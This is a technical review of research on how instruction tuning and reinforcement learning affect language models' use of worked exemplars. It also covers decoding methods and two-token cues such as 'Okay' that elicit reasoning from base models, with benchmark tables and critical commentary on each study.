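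On tasks where the exemplars supplied new information, the tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general ability benchmarks, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 and less accurate in 2. A poor match between prompt and chat template probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three layouts for each tuned model and reported the best. They suggest that tuning may create priors too strong for exemplars to override, and mention training on too many tasks with a single right answer as another possible cause.

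Their results also show that tuned models can be very confident in wrong answers. On one task about people's opinions, the tuned Gemma had an accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 24.4% for its base, but its loss was 10.5 instead of 2.5. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a low probability. A model this confident in its wrong answers could also get a high POSIX score whenever a rewording changed its answer.

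Those were finished models, which differ from their bases in many ways. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested the idea more directly by training models toward one of two opposite poles on each of six dimensions. Prompts could easily steer the models toward either pole at first, but as training continued, the models became harder to steer away from the pole they were trained toward, even in subject areas absent from the training data. This happened with both supervised tuning and preference training. Ordinary instruction tuning is much less one-sided, so its effect is presumably weaker.

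### Prompts with up to 128 worked solutions

Most chain-of-thought prompts contain at most about eight worked examples, but recent models can accept hundreds. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models up to 128 worked solutions. Four were ordinary tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 series, and four were reasoning models, namely QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3.

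The ordinary models improved steadily with more examples on classification tasks. On reasoning tasks their accuracy was unstable and often fell, and even Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did worse with more examples. The reasoning models generally improved on mathematics, but not smoothly. On geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 examples, 65.1% with 64 and 73.1% with 128. On questions about detective novels, its score fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128.

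Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from the worked examples in the prompt. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced every solution with a copy of the first.

| Model | Solutions | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | First one repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% |
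| Qwen3-14B | First one repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% |

They point to the lower scores with 128 repeated solutions, but the losses are only 1.3 and 2.5 points. The table suggests instead that most of the benefit doesn't depend on the steps, at least for the smaller model. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points with the correct solutions and 8.1 with the repeated one. Qwen3-14B kept about half its gain with the repeated solution. Cheng and colleagues' scrambled exemplars had similarly small effects on ordinary tuned models.

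The source of the solutions mattered much more for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 23.6% on geometry with 16 of the dataset's solutions, and 35.6% with 16 of its own solutions that had reached wrong answers. Its own solutions also made it less sensitive to the order of the exemplars, with a standard deviation across five random orders of 0.7 points instead of 3.6. The exemplars therefore influenced this model strongly, but their correctness mattered little. As in Pushkin and colleagues' experiments, the model did better with solutions in its own style.

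Chung and colleagues also report that order matters more as the number of worked solutions grows, whereas on classification tasks it matters less. When they repeated the test with new exemplars, the standard deviation across orders rose between the shortest and longest prompts from 0.8 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.8 to 1.4 for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B. Five orders are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

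### Where tuning raises sensitivity and where it lowers it

Instruction tuning usually makes answers to multiple-choice questions vary less when the prompt template changes. On open-ended requests, it usually makes answers vary more when the wording changes, though part of that increase may reflect greater confidence or closer attention to what the user asked. On BIG-Bench Hard, new templates affected most tuned models more than their base models.

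After instruction tuning, exemplars tend to have less influence when they contradict familiar meanings or describe one person's preferences, and more when their labels are arbitrary. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models more sensitive to exemplars. If they mean the exemplars' content, most of this evidence is against that suggestion. But almost all of the evidence comes from classification and prediction tasks. The studies of long worked solutions tested only tuned models, and nobody has yet run the same alterations on a base model and its tuned version while both write out their reasoning.

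## Drawing reasoning from base models by changing only how they decode

Worked examples can both prompt a model to reason and teach it how to solve the problem, so a gain from them doesn't show that the base model already had the ability. A more direct test is to give a base model only the question, keep its weights fixed, and change how tokens are chosen from its probabilities. If it then reasons well, it had the ability before instruction tuning.

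### Branching on the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, introduced CoT-decoding, which Munjal and colleagues later used on their base models. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the question in a plain "Q:" and "A:" layout, and take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer.
2. Continue greedily from each of them, which produces ten responses.
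3. Measure the model's confidence in the final answer of each response.
4. Return the answer with the highest confidence.

For an answer of n tokens, the confidence is

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (p₁ − p₂), summed over the tokens of the answer

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at that position. For example, if an answer has two tokens, and the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 for the first token and 0.80 and 0.10 for the second, the differences are 0.85 and 0.70, and Δ is their average, 0.775.

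In one GSM8K problem, a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that, so 16 glasses cost $64. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, answered "$60.00" with a confidence of 0.029. Several other responses also gave 60, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The tenth response began with "We", calculated the full price of $80, subtracted the $16 discount, and reached 64 with a confidence of 0.994.

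The method depends on choosing by confidence. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding and 72% with CoT-decoding, but only 37% when Wang and Zhou chose the most probable of the ten responses. Ordinary sampling didn't help Mistral-7B either, because the first token it sampled nearly always began a direct answer.

Wang and Zhou also tested the tuned version of Mistral-7B. In the third test below, the model must determine whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

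| Test | Base, greedy | Base, CoT-decoding | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 73.5% |

The base model gained more than the tuned one on every test, as the likelihood explanation predicts. When both models used CoT-decoding, the tuned model's lead shrank from 27 points to 7.5 on year parity and from 21 to 13 on GSM8K. On MultiArith it shrank only from 23.5 to 21. CoT-decoding doesn't always find or select a reasoned response, so the tuned model may still lead because it reasons better or just because it starts reasoning more reliably.

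For PaLM-2 Large, CoT-decoding raised GSM8K accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. Trying more first tokens made less difference for tuned models, and Wang and Zhou infer that tuning moves most of the reasoned responses into the first few tried. The prompt "Let's think step by step" did better than CoT-decoding for PaLM-2 Large, at 75.1%, but worse for Mistral-7B, at 17.5%.

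The method worked much less well on artificial puzzles with many steps. When the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four flips, it rose only from 48% to 55%, and guessing would score 50%. The models could often write correct solutions of one or two steps, but had trouble with three or more. Wang and Zhou think that worked examples teach the model something on such tasks, for instance to write down the state after every step. If they are right, part of the improvement from worked examples on these tasks comes from new information.

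### Resampling toward more probable solutions

CoT-decoding tries different openings, while the method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) can revise a response at any point. It is designed to sample whole responses in proportion to p(response)^α, with α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Low temperature also favors probable text, but it adjusts the probabilities of each token without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a model chooses opening A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. It chooses opening B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete B response has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model chooses A only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of the complete responses to the fourth power increases A's share to 61%, because A leads to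 the most probable single response.

Sampling exactly in this way would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α · q(old | new)/q(new | old))

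The q terms correct for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each version. After ten rewriting attempts, the model adds the next block and repeats the process. The method never checks whether the answer is right. On MATH-500, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Resampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
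| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

These MATH-500 scores come close to those of the Qwen models after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.2% with resampling, while the version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 56.1%. But low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement on MATH-500 (19 of 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13 of 21 for Qwen2.5-7B). The Phi model is instruction-tuned, although the paper lists it as a base model, so its results don't show what a model can do before tuning.

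*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which proposes a version that needs less computation, takes these results as strong support for the view that the reasoning is already latent in the base model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation of why the method works. They found that such samplers don't reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6% on MATH-500 with a newer variant and 70.0% with a much simpler procedure. The simpler procedure generated 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, copied the four most probable and dropped the rest.

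Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the intended distribution more closely. The base model collapsed into very short responses, since each added token lowers a response's total probability. Its tuned version didn't collapse and reached 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. They suggest that tuning had given it a stable expectation of response length. Wang and Zhou's 37% result also shows that the most probable response isn't always the best reasoned one. Still, the simple procedure selected only solutions that the base model had generated, using only the model's own probabilities.

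The gain also depends on the baseline. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's algorithm on three newer base models and compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The algorithm added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, or 18–27% of what reinforcement learning added. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it gave no consistent improvement.

### Two fixed tokens at the start

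Wang and colleagues tried the simpler method of starting every response with the same one or two tokens. They got the idea from how Olmo-3-7B began its answers to MATH-500 problems. The last sentence of the prompt had no full stop, so the base model usually began by adding one. If it then left a blank line, it nearly always continued with "Okay" and was right 72% of the time. If it started a new line without a blank one, it often wrote "Answer" or "Problem" and was right only 25% of the time.

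In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. Olmo gave 1002 when its response began with "Answer". When the response began with a blank line and "Okay", Olmo wrote 335 tokens of reasoning and reached the right answer, 1251.

To find such openings, which they call token cues, Wang and colleagues used 30 training problems without their answers:

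1. A beam search, which extends the most probable openings one token at a time, found 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was already fairly likely to write.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem after each opening.
3. The researchers measured how much the final answers agreed, using the entropy H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a. H is 0 if all 16 agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers.
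4. They discarded any opening that left too many responses without an answer, and chose the one with the lowest average entropy.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" as the cue. In a check against 500 openings, this cue scored within 1.1 points of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright,". The next table compares the base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning.

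| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, cue | Olmo-3-7B, after RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue | Qwen3-14B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
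| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

On MATH-500, a two-token cue brought both base models to about the level of their versions trained with reinforcement learning. Olmo still scored well below its trained version on AIME, and the cue slightly lowered Qwen's programming score.

The cue mostly made Olmo more reliable on problems it could already solve. With 16 tries and no cue, the base model solved 94.0% of MATH-500, and the cue raised this only to 95.4%. In the accuracy formula, the gain in reliability looks like a large change in r, the probability of starting to reason.

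The choice of tokens matters. With ten random openings, Olmo scored between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, around or below its score without a cue. The blank line and "Okay" each worked nearly as well alone as together. But "Okay" directly after the prompt ranked 542nd among possible first tokens, so CoT-decoding with ten or twenty branches would probably never include it.

The effect of inserting "Okay" also depended on where Wang and colleagues placed it. Olmo scored about 70% when they inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, but 23–30% when they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth, below the 38% it scored without an insertion. Wang and Zhou had noticed that branching later in a response caused a similar problem, because a model that had already written a wrong answer seldom corrected it.

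Longer responses don't explain the gain. The cue raised Olmo's average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as the cue and scored lower than using no cue. With all responses cut off at the same length, those with the cue scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Without the cue, it took a majority vote over nine responses to match the accuracy of one response with it.

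### What reinforcement learning does to the opening

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. This fits the earlier finding that the base and trained models' predictions differ most at the first two tokens.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the opening caused the gain by having one Olmo model start a response and the other finish it. The starting model wrote everything through the second token after the first blank line.

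| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Reinforcement-learned model | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement-learned model | Reinforcement-learned model | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement-learned model | Base model | 77.7% |

The score depended almost entirely on which model wrote the opening. When both models continued from the same kind of opening, the trained model had no advantage. This is the strongest evidence for a likelihood explanation of reinforcement learning, at least for this model and benchmark.

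### Cues, exemplars and tuned models

Wang and colleagues tested base models on MATH-500 with two prompts. One showed only four standard worked examples, and the other gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning. This also allows a comparison between worked examples and a simple instruction to reason, though the two prompts' cues differ slightly.

| Base model | No exemplars, no cue | No exemplars, cue | 4 exemplars, no cue | 4 exemplars, cue |
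|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2% | 73.6% | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 71.5% | 47.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 86.6% | 52.3% | 83.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20.9% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 38.2% |

Four exemplars raised the accuracy of the Olmo and Qwen models by at most 3.6 points, and lowered Qwen3-14B's by 20. Adding a cue after the exemplars then raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points, so a few solved problems may not bring out a base model's best reasoning. One likely reason is style. The exemplars show short textbook solutions, while "Okay" leads Olmo to write long ones with self-checks. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of its responses after "Okay", compared with 5% after "To". For SmolLM3-3B, exemplars and the cue each raised accuracy by about 20 points, but combining them gave no further gain, perhaps because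 they had the same effect.

Cues made little difference to models after full post-training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 92.1% to 93.7%, and the Olmo model tuned for long reasoning didn't improve. Qwen3-4B gained 7.5 points and Qwen3-14B gained 6.2 with their long-reasoning mode off, but neither gained anything with it on. These models presumably start reasoning without help. But even without a cue, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 14 points higher than the base model's best score with one. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but a cue probably doesn't account for everything that post-training added.

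After reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-32B closely resembled Munjal and colleagues' tuned models, which did badly until they saw exemplars. It scored 89.7% with the prompt from its training but only 54.3% with another prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Supplying the cue raised the lower score to 92.4%. The model could still reason with the second prompt, but it had learned to start reasoning mainly in response to the first, which fits the format-match explanation. The unusual JSON prompt could have had a similar effect on Munjal and colleagues' models. Prefilling their responses with a suitable opening would test this.

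### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

"Okay" contains no information about how to solve a problem. Wang and colleagues suspected that it worked because it appeared with reasoning in Olmo's training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions written by other models) in Olmo's mid-training, the 100-billion-token stage that followed general pretraining.

They tested this by starting from Olmo-3-7B as it was just before mid-training and repeating that stage, shortened to 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the data. The first was unchanged. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the "Question:" labels in a collection of short questions and answers to "Okay,". All three runs used the same starting weights, data order and random seed.

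| Start of the response | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also moved to short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After ordinary training, when the model's response to an algebra problem began with "Chicken", it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the renaming, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still treated chickens as birds and food in ordinary sentences. In a repeat of the experiment with all 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", about the same as with "Okay".

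"Okay" kept working after the renaming, probably because it had already helped before this stage of training. It stopped working only when the researchers taught the model to associate it with short questions, and the model then tended to write another question instead of solving the one in the prompt. Frequency in the reasoning traces doesn't fully explain which words work, since "Hmm" opened just 13 of about 149,000 traces but worked nearly as well as "Okay" in the original model. The model may have learned from ordinary text that people use the two words in similar ways.

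Wang and colleagues similarly changed an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the same 10 billion tokens of data. They then put one phrase or the other in the prompt, without supplying any of the response.

| Instruction | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% |

The nonsense phrase "duck duck goose" went from about six points behind to slightly ahead. The effect is much smaller than for "chicken", and both scores are low. "Step by step" also improved, even though the researchers had removed it from this stage of training, so some of the rise for "duck duck goose" may have nothing to do with the phrase. Testing a meaningless phrase that they hadn't put in the data would help separate the phrase's effect from a general improvement.

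Even so, these experiments suggest that Kojima and colleagues' prompt, "Let's think step by step," may work partly because it often came before worked solutions in the training data, as well as because of what it means. Its success is still good evidence that a model can reason, because neither the meaning nor the association supplies any arithmetic.

The same could be true of exemplars. A solved problem in the prompt looks like part of a textbook or a set of sample answers, and may lead the model to produce the text that usually follows in such sources. That would help explain why Cheng and colleagues could scramble the solutions without hurting performance much. But Wang and colleagues didn't edit the data associated with exemplars, and exemplars can also supply methods and conventions that a two-token cue can't.

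Associations can also depend on layout. In a similar experiment with SmolLM3-3B, moving "Okay" to short questions lowered its accuracy as a cue to 2.4% when it followed a blank line, but it still gave 25.0% when it followed the special tag that opens reasoning in the model's training data. Tuning on a particular chat template could create the same kind of dependence.

### Harder problems and other models

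Harder problems seem to require more than a well-chosen opening. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The base model scored 10.0%, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 19.3%. Starting every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's score to 13.2%, closing 35% of the gap. This test may understate what an opening can do, because Zhang and colleagues didn't search for the best one. Wang and colleagues' search had chosen "To determine" for this model.

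Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, while the base model wrote everything else. The score rose to 18.4%, although the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in a response of some 6,200. Wang and colleagues found that the models differ little after the first two tokens, but this result is an average over positions, so it can hide occasional differences that matter in a long solution.

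The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per response, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points lowered its score to 4.5%. The benefit apparently depends on pausing where something needs checking. The trained model's choice of when to pause could reflect a better ability to notice mistakes, which the simplest likelihood explanation leaves out.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that some recent base models can solve difficult problems without worked examples, but that few attempts succeed. Starting well is therefore not enough to make a model reliable.

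The best results for cues may also depend on the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's and SmolLM3's training data. Olmo's cue already helped at the end of general pretraining, but its advantage grew during mid-training. An older base model might have no cue that works as well.

Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained only by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning changes how a response continues as well as how it opens. Swapping openings between a base model and its instruction-tuned version would show how much of the difference comes from the opening and how much from the continuation. Wang and Zhou's results for Mistral-7B suggest that the opening also matters for instruction tuning, but a sizeable gap between the base and instruction-tuned models remains on arithmetic.

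Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception. Without exemplars it scored 0.5% on MATH-500, and 94% of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program could find. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried raised its score above 2%. Four exemplars raised it to 18.7%, and adding a cue after them lowered it. Some of the gain must come from showing the model how to present an answer, so exemplars can help a base model in a way that a good opening can't.

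## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo's training data, which changed the word that made the model reason. Other researchers have run similar experiments with exemplars, tuning copies of one model on the same problems while varying which exemplars, if any, appear in the training prompts.

### Training prompts with and without exemplars

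Fu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on multi-step arithmetic. They had OpenAI's code-davinci-002 write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems, and kept the roughly 130,000 that reached the right answer. They then arranged this material in four formats:

| Format | Training prompt | Output to learn |
|---|---|---|
| In-context answer-only | Four problems with answers, then a new question | Answer |
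| In-context chain of thought | Four problems with steps and answers, then a new question | Steps and answer |
| Zero-shot answer-only | The question alone | Answer |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | The question alone | Steps and answer |

They tuned one copy of FlanT5-3B on the two formats with exemplars and another on the two without, and tested both on held-out GSM8K problems throughout training. The first copy improved on test prompts both with and without exemplars, while the second gradually lost its ability to use exemplars.

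FlanT5 had already been instruction-tuned on data that included exemplars, so the experiment shows that further training can erase an ability that earlier tuning supported, but not what a first round of tuning does to a base model.

It is also unclear whether the first copy was still using the exemplars. A solved problem about a library contains no facts needed to solve one about a baker, so a model could learn to ignore the exemplars and score just as well with or without them. Altering the steps in the exemplars would have shown whether the model was using them.

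Whatever the first copy retained may also have been specific to GSM8K. Fu and colleagues trained their main models on a mix of all four formats, but chain-of-thought accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard still collapsed. Training on exemplars from one kind of problem apparently didn't preserve the models' response to exemplars from another.

The parallel that Fu and colleagues draw with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 is suggestive at best, because OpenAI hasn't published the tuning data.

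### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) took a 3-billion-parameter T5 that had not been instruction-tuned and tuned it on more than 1,800 tasks, with a mix of zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. They then repeated the tuning, leaving out one ingredient each time. Two of the ingredients, input inversion and mixture balancing, are unrelated to exemplars or reasoning. Input inversion turns a task around, for example by having the model write a question to fit an answer. Mixture balancing adjusts how much of the data comes from each source. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

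| Tuning data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 18.6 / 23.3 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No input inversion | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| No mixture balancing | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 13.8 / 15.4 |

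Exemplars in the prompt raised the MMLU score by 2.1 points when the model was tuned on the full mix, but lowered it by 8.6 points when the tuning data had no few-shot prompts. On eight tasks that were part of the tuning data, leaving out the few-shot prompts turned a gain of 1.0 point from exemplars into a loss of 10.3. These results are good evidence for the format-match explanation.

The BIG-Bench Hard results with chain of thought don't fit format match so well. Leaving few-shot prompts out of the fine-tuning data lowered the few-shot score by 11.9 points and the zero-shot score by 15.3, so the gain from exemplars rose from 1.3 points to 4.7. A strict version of format match predicts that the gain would fall.

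Leaving out the chain-of-thought data lowered the few-shot chain-of-thought score from 35.2 to 12.0, and the model then did 18 points better when it answered directly. The lack of worked solutions can't be the whole reason for this drop. Removing input inversion or mixture balancing did almost as much damage, and the same T5 scored 26.9 after tuning on the older Flan 2021 collection, which predates the addition of chain-of-thought prompts. A model this small may be barely able to solve these problems, so that many changes to its data would lower its score.

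The collection comes from a 2022 paper by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues on Flan-PaLM and FlanT5. According to Fu and colleagues, that paper showed that small models can reason step by step after all, if the tuning data include chain of thought as one type of instruction. Longpre and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this, since the T5 model did best on chain-of-thought prompts from BIG-Bench Hard when its tuning data included worked solutions.

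### Why mixing formats helped both

Longpre and colleagues found that making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot could improve zero-shot accuracy considerably, and that making at least 10% zero-shot improved few-shot accuracy. They had expected a trade-off between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy, especially in a small model. The best results came from mixes with anywhere between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts.

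These experiments don't test why training on prompts both with and without worked examples helps the model with each format. A likely reason is that practice in one format carries over to the other, because both mostly require the model to recognize the task, read the last question and answer it. Seeing both may also keep the model from tying a task to a single layout.

However, some zero-shot scores were higher without few-shot prompts in the tuning data. On five sets of chain-of-thought problems, the score was 38.9 without them and 35.8 with them. The score for direct answers on BIG-Bench Hard was also slightly higher without them.

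### The same trade-off in a recent model

T5 dates from 2019 and, unlike the models behind current chatbots, has a separate encoder for the prompt. Lee, Sohn and Lee ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026). They trained it further on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, using step-by-step explanations written by GPT-4.1 mini and prompts without examples.

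The experiments also varied which parameters the training could change. In attention layers, the query and key matrices determine how much the model attends to each earlier token, and the value matrix determines what it takes from that token. One version trained only the value matrix and added some few-shot prompts.

| Further training on humanities | Humanities, 0-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | Exemplar gain | STEM, 0-shot | STEM, 7-shot | Exemplar gain |
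|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 6.5 | 70.7% | 71.8% | 1.1 |
| Query, key and value; no exemplars | 69.3% | 66.1% | −3.2 | 68.3% | 66.7% | −1.6 |
| Value only; no exemplars | 70.2% | 67.8% | −2.5 | 65.2% | 71.4% | 6.1 |
| Value only; some exemplars | 69.6% | 68.4% | −1.3 | 52.3% | 65.3% | 13.0 |

When all three matrices could change, training without exemplars raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities by 5.7 points and lowered 7-shot accuracy by 4.1. After this training, exemplars reduced the model's accuracy in all four subject groups, where they had previously improved it.

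The individual changes are small for a test of this size. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 test questions across four subject groups. If the groups were equal, each had about 250 questions, and a 4-point fall is about ten questions. They also chose the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot accuracy on humanities, which could favour versions that lost more few-shot accuracy. Still, the changes are in the same direction as those in the T5 results.

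### A model simple enough to solve

To explain the trade-off, Lee and colleagues analysed a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in language models. Its job is to predict a number y from a list of numbers x, where

y = θᵀx + noise

and θ is a set of weights that defines the task. In pretraining, the model trains on many tasks whose θ averages zero. With no exemplars, its best prediction is therefore zero. With enough exemplars of x and y, it can make accurate predictions for whatever θ produced them.

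Now tune all the weights on a single task, θ₀, without exemplars. The optimal solution stores θ₀ in the value matrix and sets to zero the part of the query-key matrix that compares the new x with the exemplars. If the prompt then contains n exemplars, this solution predicts

ŷ = [θ₀ᵀx + Σ(θ₀ᵀxᵢ + yᵢ/w)] / (n + 1), summed over the exemplars

where w is an arbitrary positive constant. With no exemplars, the prediction is θ₀ᵀx, which is as good as possible. Each added exemplar dilutes that correct answer. When there are many, the exemplar terms average out to zero, the term for the actual question shrinks toward zero, and the prediction becomes useless.

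Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.1 and θ₀ᵀx has a variance of 1. Before tuning, the average squared error falls from 1.1 with no exemplars toward 0.1 with very many. After tuning, it rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The harm occurs even on the task used for tuning, so it doesn't require a mismatch between the training and test tasks.

The analysis suggests freezing the query and key matrices and tuning only the value matrix. If x has five components, the error would then be about 0.32 without exemplars and 0.11 with very many. In Qwen, tuning only the value matrix reduced the drop in 7-shot accuracy on humanities from 4.1 points to 2.4, but this is weak support for the remedy because the difference amounts to perhaps four questions. A real model also doesn't have to weight everything in the prompt equally, as the solution in the analysis does, so exemplars should dilute its answers much less.

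### Exemplars that are useful in training

Including exemplars in the training prompts isn't always enough to keep a model using them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translating English into four languages, writing database queries, and converting requests in several languages into a formal notation.

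For each task, they compared three training conditions: no exemplars, randomly chosen exemplars, and the exemplars most similar to the question. They then measured how accuracy depended on the similarity between the test question and the closest exemplar in its prompt.

In translation, models trained with random exemplars scored about the same whether or not the test prompt contained a closely related exemplar. When the prompt contained one, they scored lower than models trained without exemplars, which in turn scored lower than the untuned models. Malu and colleagues argue that training with random exemplars does not reward a model for using related ones. Models trained with similar exemplars still used them, but usually did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar.

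These models were also somewhat more prone to copying answers from the worked examples. Malu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that no question kept its own answer, and checking whether the model still copied one.

Mixing random and similar exemplars in the training prompts worked best overall. Some prompts contained random exemplars, some contained similar ones, and some contained one similar exemplar among several random ones. Some also included paraphrases of the question with the correct answer. Models trained without these paraphrases made less use of closely related exemplars.

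This gives some reason to doubt that the first copy of FlanT5-3B was using its exemplars. If the exemplars in its training prompts didn't help with the new question, training may have taught it to ignore them. But Malu and colleagues didn't test tasks that need much reasoning, where it's less obvious what makes one problem similar to another. For example, two problems about bakers can require different methods, and one of them might require the same method as a problem about trains.

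*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* provides more direct evidence on matching the training format to the test format. Gemma-2 models were tuned separately on each of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, usually with 150 examples per task. They were trained to answer without written steps.

| Model | Tuned and tested without exemplars | Not tuned for the task, tested with exemplars | Tuned and tested with exemplars |
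|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 50.7% | 37.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

Using exemplars in both training and testing gave the best result at every size. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models tuned with exemplars were trained on every answer in each prompt, not just the last, and so learned from more answers at each step.

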